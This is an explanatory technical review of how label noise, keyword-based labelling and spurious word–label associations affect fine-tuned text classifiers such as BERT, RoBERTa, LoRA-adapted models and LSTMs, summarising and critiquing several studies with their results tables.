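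### How a pretrained encoder can ignore random noise

Experiments on text also suggest that fine-tuned encoders can tolerate a lot of random label noise. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT on 108,000 news texts with four topic labels. Changing 70% of the labels at random lowered its test accuracy by only about 10%. When that noise is spread evenly over the three wrong topics, the right label is still the most common within each topic, with 30% of the texts compared to about 23% for each wrong label. With that many examples, the difference is easy to detect.

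The result depends on when training stops. BERT reached its best accuracy before it began to fit the wrong labels, and then got worse as it memorised them. Zhu and colleagues therefore used early stopping, which means checking the classifier regularly on a separate validation set and keeping the version that scores best.

*Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) describes this process in more detail. The task was to mark the names of people, places and organisations in news text, so each word had its own label. The researchers gave some of the training words random wrong labels and followed BERT through three phases:

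- **Fitting:** BERT learns the common patterns, and accuracy rises quickly on both training and validation data.
- **Settling:** accuracy barely changes for several passes through the data, and BERT keeps predicting the right labels for words whose training labels are wrong.
- **Memorisation:** BERT learns the wrong labels one by one, and validation accuracy falls.

When training stopped in the settling phase, 30% label noise lowered performance by only 0.9%. RoBERTa behaved the same way. A network with BERT's design but no pretraining had no settling phase, so the robustness comes mainly from pretraining. This fits Qiao and Low's experiments, in which the small digit network memorised most of the wrong labels and the pretrained image networks memorised fewer.

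*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) finds a similar order of learning in a mathematical analysis of a two-layer network without pretraining. The data are much like those of Shen and colleagues, with a genuine feature and a patch of random detail in each example. In the first stage, the network learns the genuine feature, and its predictions match all of the correct labels and none of the wrong ones. In the second stage, it fits some of the wrong labels by memorising the random detail in those examples.

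The analysis also gives a lower bound on the error that memorised details cause when they reappear, as when a new review mentions a lighthouse. Its test examples reuse random patches from the training set. At the end of the second stage, the error rate on these examples is at least half the noise rate, or half the lower rate if the two labels have different rates. With 20% noise, the network therefore misclassifies at least one in ten of them. The proof is for a small network trained on artificial data.

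Stopping early does not remove a spurious link that the classifier learns in the first phase. A frequent spurious word is also a common pattern, and a classifier that relies on it cannot easily distinguish a correctly labelled minority example from a mislabelled one. BERT also has trouble with rare patterns. When *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* removed most sentences containing place names from the training set, BERT needed about 25 examples of a place before it predicted the place label at all, and about 100 before its performance levelled off. This result concerns rare labels rather than rare word–label combinations, but a small dataset will often contain fewer than 25 minority examples of a given spurious word.

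The same problem affects a common way of cleaning data. Each training example has a loss, a number that is high when the classifier's prediction disagrees strongly with the label. Wrong labels tend to have high losses early in training, so developers can remove the examples with the highest losses. But suppose a classifier has so far learned only the "book" and "movie" rule in the 200 reviews with 20% noise. The 52 exceptions to that rule will have the highest losses. Removing them leaves 148 reviews, of which 144 have the right label, so the data look much cleaner. Yet "book" and "movie" now predict every remaining label, and all 16 correctly labelled minority examples are gone.

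### Why keyword rules teach the keyword

Random noise is convenient for experiments, but many real labelling errors follow a pattern. Zhu and colleagues also tested BERT on short news texts in Hausa and Yorùbá, two widely spoken African languages, that had been labelled using lists of keywords. For example, the rule for the topic "Africa" used a list of African countries and their capitals. The texts also had hand-made labels, so the researchers could count the errors.

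*Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (2023) repeated the experiment with more methods for handling noise. The table combines its accuracy figures with the dataset details from Zhu and colleagues. Both studies used a multilingual version of BERT and scored it against the hand-made labels.

| | Hausa | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|
| Training texts | 2,045 | 1,340 |
| Topics | 5 | 7 |
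| Wrong labels from the keyword rules | 50% | 33% |
| Accuracy after training on hand-made labels | 82.7 | 76.2 |
| Accuracy after training on keyword labels | 47.0 | 64.7 |
| Accuracy with the best noise-handling method | 49.3 | 68.1 |

BERT's accuracy on Hausa fell by about 36 points when half the labels were wrong, far more than it fell on English news with 70% wrong. The English dataset was over 50 times larger, so the comparison is not entirely fair. But size can't explain the whole difference, because BERT reached 82.7% accuracy when trained on the same 2,045 Hausa texts with correct labels.

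Keyword errors are so damaging because a classifier that learns the keyword has fewer exceptions to memorise than one that learns the topic. Suppose that the rule gives the label "Africa" to every text that names an African country, including a report about a football match in Egypt that belongs under sport. If 40 of 200 training labels are wrong for this reason, a classifier that learns the topics has to memorise 40 exceptions, while one that checks for country names has none to memorise.

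More data makes this worse. With 400 texts, the counts are 0 and 80. The genuine rule's disadvantage grows with the dataset because the labelling procedure never produces a minority example, whereas under random noise its advantage would grow. Developers who use keyword rules hope that the classifier will also learn words that tend to accompany the keywords, and it may to some extent. But the labels give it no way to learn to disregard a country name when the text is about something else.

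Pretraining probably doesn't help much against this. An encoder that already represents country names in similar ways may even learn the keyword list more easily. Zhu and colleagues compared the losses on right and wrong labels when training stopped. With random noise, a wrong label had a higher loss than a right one more than 90% of the time. With the keyword labels, the two were much harder to tell apart, which suggests that BERT learned both at similar rates, without a long phase of fitting only the right ones.

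Removing texts with high losses also does little to clean up labels that a keyword rule got wrong, because a classifier that has learned the rule gives those errors a low loss. *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* trained BERT on part of the data, removed the high-loss texts from the rest, and repeated this until it had covered the whole training set. The share of wrong labels fell only from 50% to 47% in Hausa and from 33% to 31% in Yorùbá. Accuracy hardly changed in Hausa and fell by about 2.5 points in Yorùbá.

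Both studies measured accuracy, but neither determined which words BERT used. One would expect the large drop and the overlapping losses if BERT had learned the keywords, but they are indirect evidence. A direct test would be to swap the country names in the texts and check whether the predicted topic changed.

Human errors can also depend on the text, because annotators disagree most about unclear cases. *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* imitated such errors by using labels from several annotators. With 30% noise of this kind, accuracy fell only from 85.0% to 82.0% on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but from 91.0% to 73.0% on marking the parts of speech in tweets. The researchers suspect that many sentence pairs were ambiguous, so a supposedly wrong label was often defensible. The percentage of wrong labels is therefore a poor predictor of lost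 accuracy unless one also knows where the errors come from. No method for handling noise gave consistent gains across all the datasets.

### Errors from documents and language models

Another easy way to label a sentence is by the document it comes from. Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?*, trained a multilingual BERT to recognise difficult sentences. They labelled every sentence from Wikipedia complex and every sentence from Vikidia, a similar encyclopedia for children, simple. They only used pairs of articles on the same subject, so the topic didn't reveal the label. But Wikipedia contains many simple sentences, which were all wrongly labelled complex.

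Khallaf and Sharoff's main result is a large improvement from removing suspicious sentences. They measured AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random complex sentence above a random simple one, so guessing scores 0.5. For English, filtering raised AUC from 0.52 to 0.92. For French, where the dataset was about six times larger, AUC was already 0.92 without filtering, and the best method raised it only to 0.94. They attribute the difference to the amount of data.

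That explanation is doubtful. The "smaller" English dataset still had about 363,000 sentences, and the score rose from 0.52 to 0.92 after one filter removed only 476 of them. So few sentences are unlikely to have misled the classifier that badly. A score of 0.52 is close to what a classifier gets by giving every sentence the same label. English also had 15 complex sentences for every simple one, compared with 6 in French. The classifier trained on the unfiltered English data probably failed to learn the task for some other reason, such as this imbalance.

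The manual check is more informative. The researchers read 230 English sentences that three different filters had all flagged as suspicious. They found nothing wrong with 92 of these, and only 46 had the wrong difficulty label. The most common fault was damaged text, such as broken sentences and leftover formatting. Automatic filters evidently flag unusual texts as well as wrong labels, so they may discard unusual but correct examples that a classifier needs.

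Developers increasingly use a large language model to label texts and then fine-tune a smaller, cheaper classifier on those labels. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, tested this with the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen2.5. They trained RoBERTa on each model's labels and on the original labels of four datasets. All scores in the table are percentages. F1 is again averaged over the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

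| Task and measure | Original labels | Labels from the 3-billion model | Labels from the 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, accuracy | 93.8 | 93.3 | 93.0 |
| Product categories, accuracy | 96.3 | 66.1 | 92.7 |
| Political manifestos, accuracy | 83.6 | 66.0 | 71.5 |
| Toxic tweets, accuracy | 91.1 | 86.9 | 83.9 |
| Toxic tweets, F1 | 75.2 | 65.2 | 56.5 |

The language model's labels were nearly as good as the originals for film reviews but much worse for harder tasks. On toxic tweets, F1 fell far more than accuracy. Lu and Smith read the errors and found that both the language model and the classifier trained on its labels did badly on the rarer classes.

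Lu and Smith explain this by splitting the classifier's expected error into two parts: the distance between the true labels and the language model's labels, and the distance between the language model's labels and the classifier's predictions. More labels from the same model can reduce only the second part. For example, if the language model labels every comment containing "kill" as toxic, even a million of its labels will include no example that corrects the mistake. Consistent with this, classifiers trained on model-written labels stopped improving earlier as the number of training texts grew.

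Classifiers trained on labels from language models were also less stable. Lu and Smith trained each classifier five times. With the original labels, 88.5% of the predictions on toxic tweets were the same in all five runs, compared with 47.4% with labels from the smaller language model and 77.5% with labels from the larger one. Two developers who followed the same procedure could therefore get classifiers that disagree about many individual comments.

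Both language models were small even by 2025 standards, and Lu and Smith acknowledge that better models may make the problem less important. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but there is no reason to expect the remaining ones to be random.

Replacing some of the language model's labels with the original ones helped, depending on which labels Lu and Smith replaced. Replacing the labels the model was least certain about gave an F1 of only 61.4 on toxic tweets. They got 74.1, close to the 75.2 from the original labels, by querying the model several times with different examples in the prompt and replacing the labels that changed. This method requires several queries per text and can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time, which is the kind most likely to make a classifier rely on an unrelated word.

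## How fine-tuning a pretrained encoder turns one word into a decision rule

A bag-of-words model can learn a link between "movie" and negative reviews only by changing the weight of "movie". Before fine-tuning, a pretrained encoder already represents "movie" as similar to "film" and "picture". Fine-tuning on labelled reviews can change both this representation and how the classifier uses it.

### What one training step changes

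BERT represents each token as a list of numbers called a vector. In every layer, a mechanism called attention updates these vectors with a weighted average of information from all the tokens. Pretraining tends to give similar vectors to words that can fill the same gaps in a sentence.

With two labels, the new output layer amounts to logistic regression with weights *w*, applied to the start marker's final vector *h* instead of to word counts. In the standard BERT model, *h* has 768 numbers, so the layer adds fewer than 2,000 weights to the encoder's 110 million.

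The new weights start at small random values. Each labelled text then changes the classifier in two ways:

- It changes *w* by an amount proportional to (*y* − *p*)*h*, where *y* is again the label and *p* the predicted probability.
- It changes the encoder's parameters so that *h* moves roughly in the direction of (*y* − *p*)*w*.

The second change has no counterpart in a bag-of-words model. Suppose "The book was excellent" has a positive label. The training step moves *h* towards the positive side by adjusting everything that contributed to it, including the vectors of "book" and "excellent". The formula does not distinguish the word that justifies the label from a word that happens to accompany it. A word like "the" occurs under both labels, so the pushes on its vector mostly cancel. But if "book" occurs only in positive reviews, training pushes its vector the same way as that of "excellent"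 every time, and the two vectors become more alike.

Attention can then spread such a word's influence through the whole text. *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?* (2021) points out that averaging over all the words lets a few of them dominate the sentence representation. It hypothesises that BERT behaves like a bag-of-words model when a few words are enough to classify the training texts.

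Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, measured how closely fine-tuning groups examples with the same label. They divided the examples' vectors into non-overlapping clusters that each contained only one label. For a set of questions with 50 labels, the standard BERT model needed 162 clusters before fine-tuning and 51 afterwards. Fine-tuning pushed labels further apart even in tasks where a simple classifier could already separate them. The upper layers changed much more than the lower ones.

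Fine-tuning can also remove distinctions that don't help predict the training labels. Zhou and Srikumar fine-tuned BERT to mark parts of speech, a task that gives all prepositions the same tag. They then trained a separate classifier to identify the functions of prepositions from BERT's vectors. It was right 83.2% of the time with the fine-tuned vectors, compared with 87.8% with the original ones. Fine-tuning could likewise make "book" and "perfect" harder to tell apart if both words predict a positive label.

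Zhou and Srikumar nevertheless conclude that fine-tuning largely preserves the original layout, because the distances between labels stayed correlated with their original values. Individual words could still have moved a lot, since the measure compares distances between whole labels, and a task with two labels has only one such distance.

### How unrelated words end up next to opinion words

Chew and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on Amazon reviews, filtered so that every review containing "book" was positive and every review containing "movie" was negative, and tracked individual words in the model. They repeated the experiment on online comments from the Jigsaw dataset, filtered so that every comment containing "people" was toxic.

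To find a word's neighbours, they fed the word alone to the encoder, between the usual start and end markers, and averaged the vectors from the last layer. They did the same for all 50,265 entries in RoBERTa's vocabulary, then picked the entries whose vectors had the highest cosine similarity to the word's, meaning they pointed in the most similar direction. The table shows some of the neighbours before and after fine-tuning.

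| Word | Label in the filtered data | Neighbours before | Neighbours after |
|---|---|---|---|
| movie | negative | film, music, online, picture | baffled, flawed, overwhelmed, disappointing |
| book | positive | cook, store, feel, meat | benefited, perfect, reassured, amazingly |
| people | toxic | women, things, money, person | stupidity, idiots, hypocrisy, coward |

Chew and colleagues summarise this drift in a spurious score. They take the word's 100 nearest neighbours before fine-tuning and the 100 nearest afterwards, and give each neighbour to a reference classifier trained on unfiltered data. The score is the average absolute difference between the two sets of predictions:

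(1/*K*) Σ |*f*(*N*ᵢ before) − *f*(*N*ᵢ after)|, with *K* = 100.

Here *f* is the reference classifier's probability for one of the labels. Suppose fine-tuning changes the closest neighbour from "film", with a 50% probability of being positive, to "flawed", with a 5% probability. This pair then contributes 45 points to the average.

| Word | Score after filtered training | Score after unfiltered training |
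|---|---|---|
| film | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| movie | 67.4 | 0.09 |
| people | 28.7 | 2.8 |

"Film" is a useful control because it means nearly the same as "movie", but the filter left it alone. Its neighbours barely changed in polarity, so the drift came from the link between "movie" and the label, not from fine-tuning on reviews in general.

The same thing happens with words that nobody filtered. In SST-2, "Spielberg" moved towards "exquisite" and "remarkable". In the Jigsaw sample, 94% of the comments mentioning "Canada" were toxic, and the word's neighbours changed from "Spain", "Australia" and "Italy" to words like "ridiculous" and "stupid".

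Chew and colleagues' claim that words such as "movie" lose their meaning during fine-tuning goes a bit further than the evidence. Before fine-tuning, the neighbours of "Spielberg" included "spiegel", "goldberg" and "iceberg", so the measure partly reflects spelling. It also tests each word without context. A classifier that labels the one-word text "movie" negative will probably represent it much like other texts it labels negative, even if it still distinguishes movies from other things in a longer review.

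The score is also an imperfect way to find spurious words. When Chew and colleagues ranked all words by it, human annotators judged between 40% and 53% of the top 50 to be unrelated to the label, depending on the dataset. Wang and colleagues' method reached 32% on SST-2, the one dataset where the two were compared. Many genuine words probably score highly because fine-tuning has to separate opposites like "good" and "bad", which pretraining gives similar vectors because they appear in similar contexts.

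### Keeping the encoder close to its original state

If drift causes the error, limiting the drift should reduce it. Chew and colleagues tested four ways of doing this, which they call NFL, for "doN't Forget your Language":

- **Frozen encoder:** training changes only the output layer.
- **Constrained outputs:** the training loss includes a penalty for changing the direction of each token's vector.
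- **Constrained parameters:** the loss includes a penalty equal to the sum of (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)², where θᵢ is a parameter of the encoder and θᵢ⁰ is its value before fine-tuning.
- **Prompt tuning:** the encoder stays frozen, but training adjusts some extra vectors that it processes along with the text.

For comparison, they also fine-tuned the whole encoder on filtered data and then retrained only the output layer on unfiltered data. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. The "unfiltered" columns cover only texts that contain one of the words used for filtering.

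| Training method | Amazon, filtered | Amazon, unfiltered | Jigsaw, filtered | Jigsaw, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 95.7 | 53.3 | 86.5 | 50.3 |
| Frozen encoder | 89.5 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 70.3 |
| Constrained outputs | 92.9 | 85.7 | 78.9 | 73.4 |
| Constrained parameters | 95.3 | 91.3 | 84.8 | 80.9 |
| Prompt tuning | 94.2 | 92.9 | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| Output layer retrained on all the unfiltered data | 93.4 | 88.9 | 85.9 | 78.0 |
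| Standard fine-tuning on unfiltered data | 94.8 | 95.6 | 85.2 | 82.2 |

All four methods helped a lot, and the best ones came close to the results of training on unfiltered data, even though they used none of it. Constraining the parameters lowered scores on the filtered texts by less than two points in each dataset.

Drift is only part of the explanation. A frozen encoder cannot drift, yet its classifier was still 12 points less accurate on the unfiltered Amazon reviews than on the filtered ones, so the output layer can evidently learn part of the shortcut from the original vectors. And constraining the outputs gave "movie" a lower spurious score than constraining the parameters did (2.3 compared with 4.8), but also lower accuracy on unfiltered reviews.

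Retraining only the output layer raised accuracy on unfiltered Amazon reviews from 53.3% to 88.9%. The encoder must therefore have kept most of the information needed to judge these reviews, even though "movie" had moved next to "disappointing". The remaining gap to 95.6% suggests that fine-tuning also damaged the encoder somewhat.

The penalties have to be strong to work. Chew and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 20,000 on the Amazon data and used 15,000 in all their experiments. The approach also depends on how well the encoder was pretrained. The gap between filtered and unfiltered reviews was smaller for encoders with better pretraining, and staying close to the original encoder preserves any unwanted associations it learned from unlabelled text.

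### What happens when the cue points to the wrong label

The filtered reviews show the effect of a link disappearing. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of reversing one. They added cues to the training texts and built two versions of each test set, one with the same link between cue and label as in training and one with the opposite link.

They distinguish seven types of shortcut in three classes: the occurrence of certain words, the style of the text, and the concepts it discusses. They tested the word and style shortcuts on Yelp reviews and on an emotion dataset with only 1,619 training texts, labelled neutral, amusement, joy or excitement. In the single-word test, "honestly" appeared in none of the neutral texts, a third of the amusement texts, two thirds of the joy texts and all of the excitement texts. The table gives BERT's accuracy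 on the emotion texts for the word and style shortcuts, and on beer reviews for the two concept shortcuts.

| Class | Cue | Same link | Reversed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | the word "honestly" | 91.4 | 20.3 |
| Occurrence | any of 15 similar phrases, such as "to be frank" | 91.0 | 50.2 |
| Occurrence | a country name or a city name | 91.5 | 33.7 |
| Style | formal or casual language | 89.1 | 30.2 |
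| Style | imitation of Shakespeare or Hemingway | 73.7 | 18.7 |
| Concept | a passage about the beer's aroma or its appearance | 78.8 | 66.4 |
| Concept | an opinion on aroma that matches the rating for palate | 91.2 | 69.5 |

Accuracy fell from 91.4% to 20.3% partly because of the mix of labels. F1, which counts all four emotions equally, fell less, from 83.4 to 35.3. Accuracy probably fell further because one label was very common and BERT misclassified nearly all of its texts. Zhou and colleagues found that the same classifier was still right on 88.8% of the original texts, without the added word, so a developer who never tested it on the reversed link would have little reason to worry.

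The country and city result shows how pretraining can extend a shortcut to new words. The test texts used countries and cities that were absent from the training texts, so a bag-of-words model would have no weights for them. BERT probably already represented countries as similar to one another, so a rule learned from 150 of them carried over to the rest. In the experiment by Chew and colleagues, the rule learned for "movie" did not extend to "film", but "film" appeared in reviews with both labels, which gave the classifier evidence against extending the rule.

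Zhou and colleagues repeated the tests with three larger language models from Meta. The table shows F1 with the same link and then with the reversed link.

| Dataset and cue | BERT | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 2, 13 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions, "honestly" | 83.4 → 35.3 | 76.1 → 44.2 | 67.5 → 56.5 | 71.4 → 48.5 |
| Emotions, country or city | 84.5 → 41.8 | 74.0 → 72.1 | 71.8 → 70.8 | 77.8 → 76.7 |
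| Emotions, formal or casual | 80.5 → 31.3 | 70.7 → 34.8 | 75.4 → 39.8 | 73.5 → 42.1 |
| Yelp, "honestly" | 62.5 → 31.4 | 51.4 → 47.2 | 72.3 → 16.1 | 55.5 → 45.6 |
| Beer, opinion on aroma | 90.5 → 69.4 | 79.7 → 77.2 | 78.8 → 69.9 | 66.7 → 44.1 |

The Llama models almost completely avoided the country and city shortcut, but formal or casual language misled them nearly as much as it misled BERT. Increasing model size alone didn't consistently help. The largest model had the largest drop in the table, though it wasn't statistically significant, which suggests that results varied a lot between training runs. Zhou and colleagues suspect that better models may also be better at picking up subtle cues.

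They also tested three methods designed to resist shortcuts, but none resisted all seven types. One of them fine-tunes BERT and then retrains the output layer with more weight on minority examples, but its accuracy in the "honestly" test fell from 90.2% to 20.8%.

Llama 2 and Llama 3 are several generations old, so these scores are weak evidence of how much a current model's score would drop. A 2025 study includes a somewhat newer and larger model.

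### Fine-tuning only a small number of weights

Developers often adapt large models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes far fewer computing resources than adjusting every weight. LoRA keeps each pretrained weight matrix *W* fixed and learns a correction *BA*, where *B* has *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows, and *r* is the rank. For a 768 × 768 matrix, a rank-1 correction has 1,536 adjustable numbers instead of 589,824.

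Like NFL, LoRA limits changes to the encoder, but Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA Users Beware* that it doesn't prevent shortcuts. They studied training data in which texts with one label contained irrelevant material, such as dates, country names or leftover web formatting. This can happen by accident, for example when the texts for each label come from a different website.

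In the most extreme case, every film review with one label in the training set contained a single date. When every test review also contained a date, the fine-tuned model assigned 24,686 of 25,000 to that label, almost regardless of the opinions they expressed. When the date accompanied the other label in training, the model assigned 24,488 test reviews to that other label.

In most of Mateos Salles and colleagues' experiments, only half of the training reviews with one label contained the irrelevant material. They then compared accuracy on a test set contaminated in the same way with accuracy on a clean one. The table shows the difference in percentage points when dates made up about a tenth of each affected review.

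| Model | Parameters | LoRA, rank 1 | LoRA, rank 64 | All weights adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic-embed-xs | 22 million | 20.1 | 7.0 | 4.6 |
| Arctic-embed-l | 335 million | 11.6 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| OpenELM | 270 million | 18.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| OpenELM | 3 billion | 8.6 | 1.2 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 1.4 | 1.1 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 1.0 | 0.9 | not reported |

The low figures for Llama 3 don't show that it ignored the dates. Only a quarter of the test reviews contained dates, so the difference can't exceed 25 points, and a one-point difference means that dates raised accuracy on those reviews by about four points. A date can only raise the score on reviews that the model would otherwise get wrong, so a model that already labels 96% of the reviews with dates correctly couldn't gain more than four points on them, however heavily it relied on dates.

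Mistral Small, the newest and largest model in the study with 24 billion parameters, had a difference of 12.3 points, or about 49 points on the affected reviews. It must therefore have misclassified roughly half of those reviews when they had no date, apparently because it had learned to treat a missing date as a sign of the other label.

The study's title attributes the problem to LoRA, but the last column doesn't really support this. With the same contamination, the two 3-billion-parameter models did worse when training adjusted all their weights. The effect of rank was also inconsistent. A higher rank usually reduced the difference under heavy contamination, but with one country name per affected review, the difference in Arctic-embed-l rose from 0.7 to 3.0 points as the rank went from 1 to 64.

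Mateos Salles and colleagues suggest checking for such contamination with attention entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its attention over a text. If token *i* gets a share *a*ᵢ of the attention, the entropy is −Σ *a*ᵢ log₂ *a*ᵢ. It is zero when one token gets all the attention and log₂ *n* when *n* tokens share it equally. In their examples, it was about 6.6 for a review with one date and 7.6 for a review with none. They recommend investigating a dataset if the entropy for one label is consistently below 95% of the entropy for the other.

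This rule needs more testing, since it has been tried only on film reviews and only with the smallest model. Entropy also depends on length, and its maximum is 0.58 higher for a text with 50% more tokens. In the examples, the review without a date was much longer than the one with a date, so length may explain part of the difference in entropy.

Rewriting the training texts with a language model is another possible safeguard. It removed most leftover formatting but usually left dates and country names in place because they look like part of the content.

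### How planted words differ from natural ones

Most of these experiments use cues far stronger than any in ordinary data. Mateos Salles and colleagues checked four uncontaminated datasets and found that almost no words occurring in at least 50 texts leave little uncertainty about the label. With two labels, this uncertainty is 1 bit for a word that appears equally often with both and 0 for a perfect predictor. For "Spielberg", which appears with the positive label 92% of the time, it is about 0.4 bits. The 50-text cut-off excludes rare words that are associated with a label by chance in small datasets, but each of those words can affect only a few later predictions.

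Weakening a planted cue makes it much less harmful. Zhou and colleagues multiplied the probability of adding "honestly" to a training text by 0.8 or 0.6, then tested BERT on the same kinds of texts as before.

| Cue strength in training | Emotions, same link | Emotions, reversed link | Yelp, same link | Yelp, reversed link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 91.4 | 20.3 | 63.4 | 36.4 |
| 0.8 | 80.2 | 49.3 | 62.8 | 54.2 |
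| 0.6 | 86.5 | 81.0 | 61.4 | 58.6 |

At a strength of 0.6, "honestly" never appeared in a neutral training text, so it remained a perfect sign that a text was not neutral. But 40% of the excited texts no longer contained it, so BERT had to learn other signs of excitement to classify them. Once it had learned those, "honestly" could add little, just as "harbour" gained little weight from reviews that "enjoyable" already classified correctly. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was more sensitive to the weak cue than BERT, and its accuracy on the emotion texts fell from 82.9% to 71.6% when the link reversed.

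Weaker links also cause drift. When Chew and colleagues let 10% or 20% of the reviews with "book" and "movie" be exceptions, the two words still moved apart and towards opinion words, though less than before. They didn't report how the exceptions affected accuracy, or measure how many predictions change because of "Spielberg" or "Canada". There is therefore stronger evidence that natural links alter a word's representation than that they alter many decisions.

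## Do simple recurrent models avoid these errors?

Most of the evidence about what the two models rely on suggests that a small LSTM is more prone than BERT to learning spurious word–label associations from a small dataset. The LSTM might seem safer because it has far fewer weights and no pretraining for a few thousand labels to distort. Some experiments do favour it, but they compare accuracy, which doesn't show what a model relies on.

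### The chatbot data on which an LSTM beat BERT

The most direct support comes from *A Comparison of LSTM and BERT for Small Corpus* (Ezen-Can, 2020), which trained an LSTM and BERT on requests to a chatbot. Each request is labeled with one of 150 intents, such as translation for "how do you say hi in french", or as "out of scope" if the chatbot can't help with it. The LSTM classified 70.08% of the test requests correctly, and BERT 67.15%.

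The LSTM's lead over BERT was larger with less training data. On the validation set, its relative lead was 2.25% with 80% of the training texts and 16.21% with 25% of them. Ezen-Can concludes that BERT overfits small datasets more than a simple LSTM does.

We would expect this pattern if LSTMs were less prone to accidental links, but Ezen-Can measured only accuracy and didn't check which words either model used. Even a quarter of the full training set of 15,101 texts is larger than many datasets that developers label by hand. Ezen-Can also added no wrong labels to the data.

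A bigger problem is that the BERT score is much lower than earlier results on the same dataset. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the dataset, reports BERT's accuracy on requests that belong to an intent and the share of out-of-scope requests that BERT recognised. The test set has 4,500 requests of the first kind and 1,000 of the second, so the two figures can be combined into an overall accuracy comparable to Ezen-Can's.

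| Classifier | Requests with an intent | Out-of-scope requests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Larson and colleagues | 96.9 | 40.3 | 86.6 |
| BERT, Larson and colleagues, half the training data | 96.4 | 40.9 | 86.3 |
| Linear bag-of-words model, Larson and colleagues | 91.0 | 14.5 | 77.1 |
| LSTM, Ezen-Can | 69.65 | 72.0 | 70.08 |
| BERT, Ezen-Can | not reported | not reported | 67.15 |

The LSTM probably beat an undertrained BERT. Even if Ezen-Can's BERT got every out-of-scope request wrong, it classified at most 82% of the other requests correctly, compared with 96.9% for the same kind of model in the earlier study, so out-of-scope requests can't explain the gap between the two BERT scores. A linear bag-of-words model also beat both of Ezen-Can's networks by at least seven points.

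Undertraining would also explain why the gap grew on smaller subsets. If the number of passes through the data is fixed, a model trained on a quarter of the texts gets a quarter of the updates. Ezen-Can doesn't report the number of passes. When Larson and colleagues halved the training data for each intent, their BERT lost only half a point on requests with an intent. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that BERT needs much more data.

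Ezen-Can also tuned the LSTM more than BERT. The study tested six LSTM designs, with test scores ranging from 7.05% to 70.08%, and used the validation set to pick the best one, but tested only one setting for BERT. The second-best LSTM scored 66.88%, slightly below BERT, so the LSTM's win depended on choosing among several designs.

Chance may also have contributed. When an encoder is fine-tuned on a small dataset, the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training texts can make one run succeed and another fail. Lu and Smith's repeated RoBERTa runs showed a milder form of this instability. Ezen-Can gives one test score per model and mentions no repeated runs.

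The LSTM's overall accuracy is higher than its accuracy on requests with an intent, which implies that it recognised about 72% of the out-of-scope requests. This is odd because no classifier that Larson and colleagues tested got above 66%, and the one that reached 66% was trained on 250 out-of-scope examples instead of 100. The LSTM may have labelled far too many requests out of scope, or one of the published figures may be wrong.

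### Other comparisons on little data

With very small datasets, the ranking is the reverse of Ezen-Can's. In *Do Not Have Enough Data?*, Anaby-Tavor, Carmeli and colleagues (2019) trained three classifiers on five texts per label. The table gives the percentage of test texts each classified correctly. The SVM (support vector machine) is a commercial classifier that predates the neural models.

| Task | Labels | Training texts | BERT | SVM | LSTM |
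|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight enquiries | 17 | about 85 | 53.3 | 35.6 | 29.0 |
| General questions | 50 | about 250 | 60.3 | 42.7 | 17.7 |
| Phone company customer support | 87 | about 435 | 67.2 | 60.2 | 26.0 |

On the flight enquiries, they also tried larger samples of up to 100 texts per label. BERT beat the LSTM at every size, with the largest lead on the smallest samples. Both this LSTM and Ezen-Can's used pretrained word vectors, so a lack of word knowledge in the LSTM can't explain why the two studies disagree.

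A second result in favour of the LSTM is more interesting, because the test texts came from different sources than the training texts. In *Lessons Learned from Applying off-the-shelf BERT*, Makarenkov and Rokach (2020) trained models to detect whether a news article takes an Israeli or a Palestinian perspective. The training set was 25,000 articles, labelled by whether they came from Israeli or Arab media, and the test set was 113 hand-labelled articles from British and American outlets. Labelling by source lets a model use anything typical of an outlet, such as its house style, to predict the label, but these cues should be of little use on articles from other outlets.

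On this test, the LSTM had an AUC of 0.966 and BERT had 0.797, where guessing gives 0.5. The test set is small, but the gap is probably too large to be due to chance, and BERT may well have learned more about the outlets than the LSTM did.

But logistic regression reached 0.964, so reading words in order with a memory isn't what helped. A linear SVM, which is the same general kind of model, scored only 0.710. Such a large gap between similar classifiers suggests that the details of the set-up probably matter more than the type of network. Article length could be one of those details, since the standard BERT model reads at most 512 tokens at a time and many news articles are longer. Makarenkov and Rokach didn't check which words any of the models relied on.

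Simple models sometimes beat BERT when labelled texts are very scarce. In *Predicting Themes within Complex Unstructured Texts*, Edwards, Rogers and colleagues (2020) classified sentences from reports on serious incidents involving children and vulnerable adults. With the smallest training set, of up to 341 sentences, BERT did worse than naive Bayes, a simple method based on word counts. With all 2,736 sentences, BERT had the best F1 score, 64 against 57 for naive Bayes. (F1 here pools the decisions on all five themes, so common themes count more.) This supports the idea that BERT needs a minimum amount of data, but Edwards and colleagues didn't test an LSTM.

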